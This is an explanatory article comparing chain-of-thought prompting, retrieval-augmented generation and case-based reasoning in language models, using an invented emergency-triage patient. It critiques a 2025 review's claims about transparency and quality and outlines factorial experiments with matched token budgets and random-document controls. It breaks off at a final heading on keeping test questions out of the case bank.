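# Comparing chain-of-thought prompting, retrieval-augmented generation and case-based reasoning in language models: transparency and answer quality

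## How the three approaches work, with one problem solved each way

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The text that the user supplies is the prompt. Developers train the model on an enormous amount of text, and what it learns is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This parametric knowledge lets the model answer many questions without looking anything up. But nobody can inspect the parameters to find the page a fact came from, and they don't include changes made after training, such as a rule that a hospital rewrote last week.

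In chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, the model writes out its reasoning steps before answering. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a document collection and gives the model the passages it finds. In case-based reasoning (CBR), an older technique now applied to language models, the system searches a collection of solved problems and has the model adapt an old solution. Each approach leaves a trace, which is whatever the system shows of how it reached its answer, such as its steps, sources or cases.

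This section uses an invented patient to show how the three approaches differ. A 58-year-old man with diabetes walks into an emergency department. He is sweating and has felt pressure in his chest for forty minutes. His pulse is 108, and his blood pressure and oxygen level are normal. The triage nurse has to place him on a five-level scale, where level 1 means he needs immediate resuscitation and level 5 means he can safely wait.

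### Chain of thought

Chain-of-thought prompting came out of Google's research division. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) started from ordinary few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by the new question. They added a chain of worked steps between the question and answer in each example. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The chain shows that two cans hold six balls, then adds five and six to get 11. They used the same eight handwritten examples for nearly all of their arithmetic tests. The model continues the pattern by writing steps for the new question before giving an answer.

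The order matters because each new token a model generates depends on everything before it, so steps written before the answer become part of the input that produces it. Wei and colleagues checked this on LaMDA 137B and PaLM 540B, Google models of the time, by having the model write either a row of dots in place of the steps or the steps after the answer. Accuracy in both variations was about the same as with no steps, so neither the extra length nor the mere presence of reasoning somewhere in the output explained the gain. In 2022, only models of around 100 billion parameters gained from the method, while smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical chains.

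*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the instruction "Let's think step by step" is enough to produce a chain, without worked examples. Developers then began training models to write chains. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) traces this shift from prompting to reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the final answer and so supply the reward. The resulting reasoning models write long chains without being prompted to. A special marker usually separates the chain from the answer. Arzhantsev and colleagues treat that split as only a parsing convention, since the model assigns its probabilities to one continuous sequence of tokens.

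For the man with chest pressure, a model might write that pressure with sweating suggests a heart attack, that diabetes raises the risk, that normal blood pressure and oxygen mean he does not need immediate resuscitation, and that he therefore belongs at level 2. Every medical fact in that chain comes from what the model learned in training. If the hospital has its own rule about chest pain, the model can use it only if someone has put it in the prompt.

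### Retrieval-augmented generation

Searching by meaning requires embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that a trained encoder computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as arrows in space. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A top-k search scores every stored text against the query and returns the k highest-scoring texts.

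Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave RAG its name and its three stages, which are indexing, retrieval and generation. They built the index by cutting a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and computing an embedding for each. A second encoder embedded the question, and the system retrieved the chunks whose embeddings had the largest inner product with the question's. The inner product is like cosine similarity but also depends on the lengths of the vectors. In training, the system retrieved five or ten chunks per question. To generate an answer, it joined the question to a retrieved chunk and passed the pair to BART, a model with 400 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards.

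They trained the question encoder and BART together on pairs of questions and answers, with no labels showing which chunk to fetch. The index stayed fixed during training, and they could replace it afterwards to update the system's knowledge. Systems that use today's large models usually skip the joint training. They take an embedding model and a language model off the shelf and paste the retrieved passages into the prompt.

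In the emergency department, the collection might be the hospital's triage manual. The system embeds the patient's description and retrieves two rules. One is that adults with chest pressure and sweating go to level 2 and get an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) within ten minutes. The other is that a pulse above 100, on its own, calls for level 3. The model reads both, answers "level 2" and cites the chest-pain rule. A nurse can open the manual and check that the rule is there, which no one can do with a fact stored in the model's parameters.

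### Case-based reasoning

CBR is much older than the other two approaches. The first system that deserves the name, Janet Kolodner's CYRUS, came out of Yale in 1983 and answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, described CBR as a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. They illustrate it with a physician whose new patient reminds them of another from two weeks earlier. Because the two patients' important symptoms are similar, the physician uses the earlier diagnosis and treatment to work out the new ones.

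To retrieve cases, the system identifies the new problem's main features and looks for the stored cases that match them best. Some features usually matter more than others, so many systems weight them. Marom (2025), in *A General Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework for Multimodal Case-Based Reasoning Applications*, defines the match score as a weighted average, with positive weights that sum to 1.

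Suppose the hospital's case bank holds two plausible matches for the man with chest pressure. Case A is a woman with diabetes who came in sweating, with a tight chest and a pulse of 70. The nurse put her at level 3. An electrocardiogram an hour later showed a heart attack, and her record lists level 2 as the correct level. Case B is a man with high blood pressure, a pulse of 110 and a sharp pain whenever he breathed in. He was also put at level 3. He had an inflamed lining of the lung, and level 3 proved correct.

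| Feature | Weight | Match with case A | Match with case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main complaint | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Vital signs | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Medical history | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Weighted total | | 0.77 | 0.67 |

Case A scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.77, and case B scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.67, so the system retrieves A. If the weights for the complaint (0.5) and the vital signs (0.3) were swapped, A would drop to 0.67, B would rise to 0.73, and the system would retrieve B, a patient with a quite different illness. Somebody therefore has to justify the weights. In triage experiments with David Leake, reported in *LLM Reliability and CBR*, Wilkerson (2024) set them by hill climbing, a search that changes the weights a little at a time and keeps the changes that help.

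The system can reuse an old solution by copying it, which is often enough when the task is to pick a category. Otherwise it has to adapt the solution. Aamodt and Plaza distinguish between transforming the old solution to fit the new circumstances and replaying the method that produced it. Early systems needed hand-built rules for this, and usually a store of general knowledge, such as a model of anatomy. A language model uses its parametric knowledge, and an instruction in the prompt may be enough to make it adapt the solution. In the example, copying the nurse's decision would repeat her mistake. The model has to use the recorded outcome, which supports level 2, and account for how the new patient differs from the old one. His faster pulse is no reason to treat him as less urgent, so level 2 still applies.

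Next, in the revision step, a person or program tests the proposed solution by applying it in the real world, asking an expert or running a simulation, and repairs it if it fails. In medicine, the result can take hours or months. Aamodt and Plaza allow the system to store the new case in the meantime if it is marked as not yet evaluated. In the retention step, the system decides which parts of the episode to keep and which features to file them under. It may also give more weight to the features that led to a useful case. Failures are worth keeping too, since a stored failure can help the system avoid the same mistake, as case A does here.

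### One formula for all three

The procedures look unalike, but the same equation describes the point at which each produces an answer. Let m stand for whatever comes between question and answer:

p(answer | question) = Σ p(m | question) · p(answer | question, m)

The left side is the probability that the system gives a certain answer. The right side sums over every possible m, multiplying the probability of getting that m by the probability of the answer given that m. In CoT, m is a chain of thought that the model generates. In RAG it is a retrieved passage, and in CBR it is a retrieved case.

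For chains the equation is exact, and Arzhantsev and colleagues use it in this form for reasoning models. Lewis and colleagues also built their RAG system on it, but as an approximation, because they summed over only the top k passages and ignored the millions of others. Suppose, for example, that the retriever gives the chest-pain rule a weight of 0.7 and the pulse rule 0.3, and that the model gives "level 2" a probability of 0.9 after reading the first and 0.4 after reading the second. The total probability of "level 2" is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. The chest-pain rule contributes 0.63 of that 0.75, or 84%, so the calculation also shows how much each source contributed.

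Hardly anyone now computes the sum. For chains it is impossible because there are too many possible chains, and a normal run generates just one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, estimated it by sampling 40 chains per question, discarding the reasoning and taking the most common answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this vote raised PaLM 540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. A chain that looks convincing may therefore lead to an answer that most of the model's other chains would not have reached. Voting requires answers that match exactly, so it works for a triage level but works badly for a computer program, because two chains can produce different programs that are equally good.

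In RAG, the usual departure from the formula is to paste all the passages into one prompt. Marom's formal account of RAG describes it this way, with the top k documents and the question combined into a single query. In the formula, m is then the whole set of passages, so the sum has only one term. This lets the model combine facts from different passages. Lewis and colleagues had a variant that instead summed over the passages afresh for each token, which let them see which passage had the most weight at each word. When it wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, one passage dominated at the start of "The Sun Also Rises" and another at the start of "A Farewell to Arms", but the weights evened out after the first token of each title. They suspected that BART could finish the titles from its parameters, and when they gave it the words "The Sun" with no passage, it completed the title. Putting everything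 in one prompt removes these weights, so anyone who wants to know which passage mattered has to find out by experiment.

CBR systems usually either retrieve a case or exclude it, with no weighting in between. Retrieving only case A amounts to setting its probability to 1 and case B's to 0, even though A's similarity score is only 0.10 higher. If the system turned the two scores into shares of their total, A would get 53% and B 47%. A reader who sees only case A cannot tell how close B came. The equation does not cover revision, which changes an answer after the model has produced it, or retention, which changes which cases exist for the next question.

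### Documents and cases

A case bank is a kind of document collection, so a system that searches one and gives the result to a language model as context is doing RAG by the ordinary definition. Marom matches RAG's retrieval to the retrieve step of case-based reasoning, and its generation to the reuse step. Marom leaves the revise and retain steps to each application, arguing that there is no general method for detecting when a model has produced a wrong solution. Detection is easier in some tasks. For example, an agent that builds machine-learning models can score each attempt on test data and keep the ones that improve the score.

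RAG and CBR still differ in what their stores contain. Wilkerson describes the difference using a distinction from the psychology of memory. Ordinary RAG returns statements about a domain, which resemble semantic memory (general knowledge), while CBR returns concrete episodes, which resemble episodic memory (memory of particular events). The triage manual gives general instructions for chest pressure. Case A records what happened to one woman, including the decision that turned out to be wrong, which a manual would not normally contain.

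The other difference is that a case bank can grow from the system's own work. In *Levels of AI Memory*, Floyd, Leake and colleagues (2025) count both case banks and RAG documents as long-term memory, but note that language models do not add to it on their own as they reason. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) describes a RAG system with this limitation. The system searches 847 passages from thirteen legal instruments and judges each text separately. When it refers a text to a human reviewer, it prints a record of the referral but does not keep it, so later assessments gain nothing from earlier ones.

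*Capturing LLM Cases for RAG Reuse* (Yin and Leake, 2026) describes a program that instead starts with an empty store. After each multiple-choice question, it saves a case containing the question, the model's response and feedback on whether the response was right. In the basic version, if the response was wrong, the program also prompts the model to explain the error and adds the explanation to the case. For the next question, it retrieves the case with the most similar question. Memento, a research agent, follows the same idea by saving its past attempts and how well they worked.

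In practice, RAG and CBR can be hard to tell apart. Wiratunga, Abeyratne and colleagues (2024), in *CBR-RAG*, built a legal system around a "casebase" of 2,124 entries, each with a question, an answer and a supporting snippet from an Australian legal document. But GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had generated the questions and answers from a legal corpus, so nobody had faced those problems, and the entries hold no record of how a solution turned out. The system also uses only the retrieval step of the CBR cycle. They fairly call this CBR-style retrieval, though it is closer to a well-organised document search than to the hospital's case bank. Cases can also turn into something like a page of the manual. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that handles hundreds of similar complaints and condenses them into one general rule about replacing damaged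 goods. In a published study comparing "RAG" with "CBR", the labels are therefore less informative than whether the store holds outcomes and whether the system adds to it.

### Three questions to ask of any trace

Retrieved passages and cases are easy to display, although many products show only a link or a title. A developer can show a chain of thought in full, shorten it or hide it. Arzhantsev and colleagues point out that even a chain shown in full is only one of the many that the model could have generated.

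A trace supports an answer if the answer follows from what the trace says. A chain that lists pressure, sweating and diabetes as signs of a heart attack and then ends in "level 4", though visible, doesn't support that answer. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains in which LaMDA 137B had reached the right answer to a maths problem. In two of them, the reasoning was faulty and the answer was right by coincidence. A trace can also support the wrong triage level if its logic is sound but it relies on an outdated manual.

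A trace is faithful if it shows what determined the answer. Even a careful reading cannot establish this, because the last term of the formula, p(answer | question, m), depends on the question as well as m. The model might go straight from "chest pressure, sweating" to level 2 using parametric knowledge and also cite the hospital's rule. The rule would be visible and would support the answer, but the answer would have been the same without it. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described the chain as a window that suggests how a model might have reached its answer, and said that a full account of the underlying computation remained an open question.

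With retrieval, too, a list of sources does not show whether they contributed to the answer. Lewis and colleagues' 2020 system got 11.8% of questions right on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, when none of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer. Some of those passages may have held useful clues and others may have contributed nothing, but the list of sources would look the same in both situations. Case-based reasoning raises the same doubt. Stocker (2026), in *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science*, gave past cases to an agent running on Google's Gemma 4 31B and examined 108 retrievals. The retrieved cases were close in meaning to the new problems (average similarity 0.882), but the code overlapped much less (0.305). These results fit an agent that borrows ideas and writes its own code, but they fit equally well with one that mostly ignores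 the cases. Stocker leaves the question to future ablations, experiments that remove the cases to see what changes.

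## What a published three-way comparison rests on

In April 2025, Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli of the company GoCharlie.ai published a direct comparison of the three approaches, *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents*. The paper is about agents, which are language models that plan and take actions such as running code or searching the web. The researchers conclude that case-based agents have clear advantages over chain of thought and RAG in transparency, domain adaptation and solution quality.

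That is an argument, though a developer choosing between the three could easily read it as an experimental finding. Hatalis and colleagues ran no experiment in which the same model answered the same questions with reasoning steps, with documents and with cases. They support their argument with a comparison table, three formulas and citations of other people's work. A reader can check each of these in an afternoon, and the same checks work on most comparisons of this type.

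### Different kinds of transparency

The most useful part of the review is its distinction between three kinds of transparency. Chain of thought offers step-based transparency by showing the reader a line of reasoning. RAG offers source-based transparency by showing where the information came from. CBR offers precedent-based transparency by showing an earlier problem and how it was solved.

For the man with chest pressure, the nurse has to check something different with each kind. For the chain, she has to judge whether diabetes raises the risk of a heart attack, which takes medical knowledge. She can look up the chest-pain rule in the manual to see whether it is there and still in force. For case A, she has to decide whether a woman with a pulse of 70 is similar enough to a man with a pulse of 108, so she needs to know which differences matter.

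A busy nurse might prefer a precedent, while the hospital's lawyer would probably want the rule, so the labels don't show that one kind of trace is better than another. They also don't show whether a trace is faithful, since a model can ignore the case that the system displays. To establish that showing precedents makes a system more transparent, someone would have to test the traces, either on readers or by changing them and checking whether the answers change.

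The claim about solution quality has less support. The comparison table has no row for quality, so the claim depends on the surrounding text and the studies it cites.

### Following the citations

To audit a cited result, a reader opens the source and records who or what was in each group, what each group received and what the researchers measured. The claim and the experiment should compare the same things, but here they mostly don't.

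For the claim about trust, Hatalis and colleagues cite Wilkerson's doctoral project paper, which summarises two separate studies that could be mistaken for one. The triage experiments measured the accuracy of language models with and without cases. The trust result comes from *Cases are King*, a user study by Gates, Leake and Wilkerson that compared four ways of presenting past cases and involved no language model. Neither study had a group that received retrieved documents. Wilkerson plans to test whether cases in a prompt can match RAG on accuracy, and whether people trust explanations built from cases more than those built from RAG data or from no added knowledge.

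Hatalis and colleagues claim that people find explanations from cases more convincing than explanations from rules. They cite a 2023 study by Sourati and colleagues, which is an odd source because it tested how well language models classify logical fallacies when they can draw on past examples, not what convinces people. Wilkerson makes nearly the same claim but cites older work, including a 2003 experiment by Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey. Gates and Leake describe that experiment in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*. Its 37 participants saw predictions of drinkers' blood alcohol levels accompanied by a past case, a rule or no explanation, and judged how convincing they were. Cases were decisively more convincing than rules. So the claim has evidence behind it, but that evidence is two decades old and compares cases with rules, not with chains of thought or retrieved passages.

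Hatalis and colleagues also cite DS-Agent, a data-science agent that did better than baselines without cases, and the legal system CBR-RAG. Set out together, the studies look like this:

| Study | What it compared | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2003 | A past case, a rule or no explanation | Blood alcohol predictions |
| Gates and colleagues | Four ways of presenting past cases | Blood alcohol predictions |
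| Triage experiments in Wilkerson | Language models with and without cases | Choosing a triage level |
| DS-Agent | An agent with cases and baselines without them | Data-science problems |
| CBR-RAG | Ways of embedding and matching the stored entries | Legal questions |

This is decent evidence that cases are worth trying. People accept them as explanations, and models have often done better with them than with nothing. But it is much easier to improve on nothing than on documents, and a model given the right page of the triage manual might have improved just as much.

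Checking the original paper matters because later descriptions of its result can be inaccurate. Three later papers describe the CBR-RAG result differently. Bergmann, Brand and colleagues (2025), in *EXAR*, write that case bases outperform unstructured retrieval from generic collections of text. Stocker writes that the retrievals are more appropriate than those from a generic vector search. McConomy, Bond and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Reason with Case-Based Structure?*, credit CBR-RAG with showing that case-based retrieval beats semantic similarity at finding precedents. But CBR-RAG itself finds its entries by comparing embeddings, which is a search by semantic similarity, so the original experiment did not contain the contrast in this last description.

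### What the formulas would need

Hatalis and colleagues define scores for explainability, E(a), adaptation to a domain, A(a,d), and quality, Q(a), but never compute them. The notation makes the comparison look like measurement, although getting numbers from these formulas would require deciding what to count and then counting it.

Explainability is the hardest of the three to define. Gates and Leake distinguish transparency, in the narrow sense of understanding how a system produced its answer, from justification, which means understanding why the answer is a good one. Transparency is close to faithfulness and justification is close to support, so combining them into a single E(a) would require measuring each separately and explaining how they are weighted.

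Gates and Leake call studies with human participants the only definitive way to measure how useful an explanation is to its readers. Only five of the sixteen CBR projects they surveyed had run such a study, and one of those five relied on two experts. The five covered four different tasks, only one of which had a public dataset. None of the datasets involved a system that adapts its cases, although language models now perform that step. To measure E(a) for the three approaches, researchers would have to show comparable readers all three kinds of trace for the same answers. Some of the answers should be wrong, because an explanation does harm if it convinces readers of a wrong answer.

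A(a,d) needs a definition of adapting well, and the obvious definitions can rank the same systems differently. Suppose a hospital moves two triage systems from adults to children. In this invented example, the document system drops from 85% correct to 70%, and the case system drops from 65% to 63%. The case system lost less accuracy, but the document system is still more accurate. If the hospital then adds 100 solved children's cases to the case system, it rises to 72% and becomes the more accurate of the two. But somebody had to collect those cases, and the document system might have gained as much from a children's manual. A usable A(a,d) would have to specify the starting point, the new material each system may have, and the effort needed to collect it.

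Yin and Leake provide an example of part of such a measurement. They plotted the running total of correct answers as their program worked through 687 high-school history questions and stored a case after each one. With gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, the program stayed close to the baseline for the first few questions and then pulled ahead, finishing at 85.0% against 82.1%, or about 20 more correct answers. Unlike a single final score, a curve like this shows how much experience a system needs before its cases improve its answers. But it isn't clear that the program was learning history. In one example, the stored case that helped came from another question about the same passage, President Johnson's veto of the Reconstruction Acts. Measuring adaptation to a domain would require keeping such closely related questions apart.

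Quality is easier to measure when the task has an answer key, as triage does once the outcome is known. Open-ended tasks need expert judges and rules for judging. Q(a) should also be based on a named model, more than one task and repeated runs. Stocker ran the Gemma 4 31B agent four times with cases and four times without in each of two data-science competitions. In one, the agent averaged 0.8147 with cases and 0.8098 without. In the other, the version without cases improved its best result by more. Q(a) would favour cases if it were computed on the first competition alone, but it could favour the version without cases if it were computed on the second alone.

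Hatalis and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks for case-based agents are lacking. Without benchmarks, nobody can assign values to A(a,d) or Q(a), so the confidence of their conclusion is hard to reconcile with this gap.

### How later papers use the review

A weakly supported claim does more damage when other papers cite it as a finding. That does not seem to have happened here, at least in five later papers that cite the review, none of which uses its comparison table as evidence that CBR beats the alternatives.

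Stocker cites the review for the weaknesses of language-model agents, such as hallucination (stating false things fluently) and poor memory between sessions. *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a general reference for CBR, and Yin and Leake cite it for an algorithm. Bergmann and colleagues list it among examples of agentic systems. When they argue that cases make a model's output easier to trace, they instead cite the 2023 user study, which is also a stretch because that study involved no language model. They also cite the logical-fallacy study to note that explainability remains a challenge when language models do case-based reasoning, which is nearly the opposite of how Hatalis and colleagues use it.

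McConomy and colleagues call the review a theoretical framework, which seems right. Writing in 2026, more than a year after the review appeared, they note that the field still lacks evidence on whether the benefits of case-based prompting carry over from one model to another, and they test part of that question themselves.

The models identify the risks in ten written scenarios about AI in real estate, choosing from a library of 87 risk patterns. Each pattern lists the conditions that make a risk likely and describes how the harm comes about. The patterns generalise from many incidents, so they are not strictly cases, but the procedure borrows from case-based reasoning. In the case-style version, the model first shortlists 15 patterns. It then marks every condition in each pattern as present, partial or absent, quoting the scenario as evidence. Finally, it traces how the harm would come about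 and adjusts its verdict to the circumstances. The chain-of-thought version gets the same library and an instruction to think step by step. The score is the share of an expert's five chosen risks that appear in the model's top ten.

| Model | No set structure | Chain of thought | Case-style steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok (xAI) | 53% | 57% | 83% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 50% | 44% | 45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55% | 47% | No usable output |

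With Grok, the case-style steps beat chain of thought by 26 points. With GPT-4o, which was already two years old, they made no real difference. In all 30 runs, DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, wrote so much that it reached its length limit before producing the required output. A table that gives each approach a single rating would hide these differences between models.

The Grok result also needs care because the chain-of-thought prompt, too, told the model to check each pattern's conditions and trace the mechanism, so both versions contained much the same advice. The case-style version added enforcement and a second round of work. Extra rounds alone probably don't explain the gain, because a four-prompt debate between model roles scored only 51% with Grok. The expert was the lead author, who chose the five risks for each scenario before seeing any output. That guards against choosing them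 to suit the results, but the answer key is still one person's judgment. Every version received the same 87 patterns, so the experiment compares ways of reasoning about a given store of knowledge. It didn't test a version that used retrieved documents or one that worked without the patterns.

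## Setting up a fair comparison

McConomy and colleagues varied how a model reasons about a single store of knowledge. A comparison of all three approaches also has to vary what the model can read and allow for combinations, because real systems mix the approaches. A triage assistant could search the manual, look up earlier patients and write out its reasoning for one man with chest pressure. It therefore helps to treat steps, documents and cases as three factors that can each be on or off, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions.

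### Eight conditions

Suppose the hospital runs all eight on the same patients and gets these invented results:

| Steps | Documents | Cases | Correct triage level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | 60% |
| On | Off | Off | 66% |
| Off | On | Off | 74% |
| Off | Off | On | 72% |
| On | On | Off | 82% |
| On | Off | On | 76% |
| Off | On | On | 76% |
| On | On | On | 83% |

In this example, adding cases to the model alone raises its accuracy by 12 points, from 60% to 72%. But a hospital that already searches its manual gains only 2 points from adding cases, and a hospital that also has the model write out its steps gains only 1. The cases mostly repeat what is in the manual. An experimenter who tested each approach only on its own would miss this overlap, and the hospital might pay for a case bank it hardly needs.

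Statisticians call this a factorial design. The main effect of cases is the average of the four differences they make, (12 + 10 + 2 + 1) / 4 = 6.25 points. An interaction is a change in the effect of one switch when another is on, such as the drop in the effect of cases from 12 points to 2 when the model has the manual.

Chong (2026), in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, used a design of this kind to test all 16 combinations of four optional parts of a RAG system. The test used 24 questions about long public documents and two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Grok 4.3. One part checked the finished answer for gaps and searched again to fill them. Another searched the documents' tables of contents. On a five-point quality scale, the check added 0.51 points without the table-of-contents search and 0.27 with it, so the two seem to fix some of the same problems. Chong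 is cautious about this overlap. It was the only one of eleven interactions clearly different from zero, and it shrank when other models scored the answers. The check also helped most on questions that needed complete, many-part answers, so a test set of only those questions would have overstated its benefit.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, a plan for a similar experiment published in 2026 before there were any data, argues that people who combine RAG techniques have no basis for predicting whether the gains will add up or cancel out. The same is true of combining reasoning steps, retrieved documents and cases.

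Testing only a balanced half of the eight conditions would save resources, but it would mix each approach's main effect with the interaction between the other two. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes a way to avoid this with four components, using eight of the sixteen combinations. With three approaches, one balanced half is each approach alone plus all three together. In the table above, those four conditions put the effect of cases at (72 + 83) / 2 − (66 + 74) / 2 = 7.5 points instead of 6.25, because the estimate also contains the interaction between steps and documents.

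A reasoning model works through steps even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. Unless the experimenter can turn the reasoning off, the "no steps" conditions will contain steps, and CoT will appear to add nothing.

### What to hold fixed

A fair comparison first needs to hold the model constant. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) initially compared six systems on 50 questions about a German guideline for oral cancer. The system that could search the guideline ran on GPT-5, while four of the others ran on different models, so a difference in scores could have come from either the guideline or the model. The study then tested five models both with and without the guideline. An automated judge scored the answers without being told which had used the guideline. Access to the guideline raised scores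 by an average of 0.64 on a five-point scale. The gain was large for the three weaker models and small or uncertain for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.

The methods should be compared on several models, because a result from one may not hold for another. *MemDelta* (Wang, 2026) compared two ways of answering questions about a user's past conversations: retrieving a few passages and pasting in the whole history. With GPT-4o-mini, they did about equally well (47.2% and 49.8%). With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the whole history scored 14 points higher. With Claude Sonnet, retrieval scored 31 points higher, partly because Sonnet often replied that it couldn't find the information in the long history.

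The systems being compared also have to use the same embedding model. Wang tested Mem0, a memory system that uses a language model to extract facts from conversations, on 88 questions. Mem0 scored 72.7% and plain retrieval scored 61.4%. When Wang changed only the embedding model used for plain retrieval, the plain retrieval score rose to 73.9%. A case-based system could likewise outscore a document-based one because it had a better embedding model, and readers would wrongly attribute the difference to the cases.

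Matching the available knowledge is harder. A case bank holds facts about patients that no manual contains, so if cases beat the manual, the reason may be the extra facts rather than the case format. To test the format, the hospital could build both stores from the same patient records, one as ordinary prose passages and the other as cases with a problem, solution and outcome. This wouldn't show whether a case bank is worth having alongside a manual. To find that out, the hospital would need to test the real manual and case bank. Feedback is also a form of knowledge. Yin and Leake's program stored whether each of its earlier answers was right, so a baseline that never receives that information is missing feedback as well as cases.

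The token budget matters because models tend to do better when they generate more text. In Self-Refine, for example, a model writes an answer, then repeatedly criticises and rewrites it. Three rounds take seven calls to the model, so the fair comparison is with a vote among seven independent answers. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) made this kind of comparison for seven methods on mathematics problems, using small Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Mirzaei generated 16 chains per question and calculated how accurate a vote among 1 to 16 of them would be, to estimate what voting achieves with the number of tokens each method used. No method was reliably better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method was reliably worse. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) had already found voting hard to beat on a matched budget, but without significance tests.

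One of Mirzaei's methods, Reflexion, has the model retry when it judges its own answer to be wrong. The smallest model judged every answer correct, so it never retried, and its score can't show whether reflection helps. An experimenter should check the logs to confirm that a component did something before interpreting its effect.

Unequal token budgets can also distort comparisons of systems that store experience. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti et al., 2026) compares a plain agent with three methods that save workflows, code or lessons from earlier web tasks. The plain agent could take up to 15 actions per task instead of 10, since it used no tokens on memory. With Gemini 3 Flash, it completed 44.8% of tasks using about 74,000 tokens each, while the memory methods completed 39% to 41% using 83,000 to 107,000. The budgets were only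 approximately matched, and the plain agent also read web pages with duplicated text removed, so the result doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of memory. But it suggests that comparing a memory agent with an agent that has a smaller token budget will overstate the benefit of memory.

Mirzaei counted only the tokens that the model wrote. That rule would miss most of the tokens that documents and cases add, because the model mostly reads them. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) counts both reading and writing against one budget. It found that voting did at least as well as debate, in which copies of a model read each other's answers, at 93% of 980 matched budgets. For the eight conditions, plotting accuracy against total tokens is better than making every condition use the same number, because a bare model has little use for extra tokens. The computation used to build a store belongs in a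 separate column, since Mem0, for example, made more than 1,000 model calls to process each conversation history before it answered any questions.

The scoring must not favour one condition either. Vollmer and colleagues removed the citations from every answer before showing the answers to three experts, but 98.5% of the time the experts still recognised which ones had used the guideline. Raters who expect such answers to be better may score them higher. Where an answer key exists, as it does for triage levels, a program can score the answers and avoid this problem.

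### Random documents, random cases and copying

Adding documents changes the prompt's length and appearance, which could affect the answer even if the documents are useless. The control is to add random passages that match the retrieved ones in number and length. Wang did this with GPT-4o-mini on 500 questions about past conversations. The model got 2.2% right with no history, 3.2% with random passages and 47.2% with retrieved ones, so the relevance of the passages accounts for nearly all of the gain.

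The length of the text added to a prompt is easy to neglect. *VibeMemBench* (2026) reports a control in which coding agents received a short passage about dumplings, the weather and a sleeping cat instead of notes from earlier tasks. Their success rate was 0.7 to 3.4 points lower than with no notes, a difference that could be due to chance. But the passage did not match the real notes in length, so the control can't rule out that a longer irrelevant passage would have a larger effect.

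A badly designed prompt can make random documents look helpful. Earlier research had reported that adding them improves accuracy, but *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans et al., 2026) traced most of the effect to the prompt and a limit of 15 tokens per answer. Llama 3 8B answered 14.6% of questions correctly when given only the passage that contained the answer, and 68.7% when 12 random passages were added. The researchers found that the model had often filled its answer with blanks and placeholder text. With a clearer prompt and a limit of 100 tokens, the benefit disappeared, and the model scored 87.0% without the random passages and 85.4% with them.

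The prompt can also exaggerate the harm done by random documents. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, instructed Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to answer only from the passages supplied. It got 77.6% right with retrieved passages and declined every question with irrelevant ones. The same model scored 83.7% when it had no passages and was allowed to use its own knowledge, so comparing only the first two conditions would wrongly suggest that retrieval was essential. For a fair comparison, every condition should give the model the same permission to use its own knowledge.

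Random cases serve a similar purpose, because almost any solved case from the bank can show the model what a good answer looks like. *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (2025) reports that worked examples chosen for their similarity to a maths problem were not reliably better than random examples, and were sometimes considerably worse. If random cases help the triage model as much as similar ones, the hospital has learned that examples are useful but has no evidence that its retrieval works. The random cases should come from the same bank as the similar ones and match them in number and length. *MedEvoEval* (Zhang, 2026), which tests simulated doctors that learn from earlier patients, includes a comparison like this, with a frozen memory bank, a fixed number of entries and one rule for shortening them.

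The last control uses no language model and simply copies the answer from the nearest case. If copying gets 78% of triage levels right and the model with cases gets 79%, adapting the old solution has added very little, however good the model's explanations sound. The copied answer should be the one that proved correct, which for case A is level 2, not the level 3 that the nurse chose. Otherwise the control repeats old mistakes that the model can avoid, and adaptation looks better than it is. Copying works for categories such as triage levels but not for multiple-choice letters, because option B in one question is unrelated to option B in the next.

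### Keeping test questions out of the case bank

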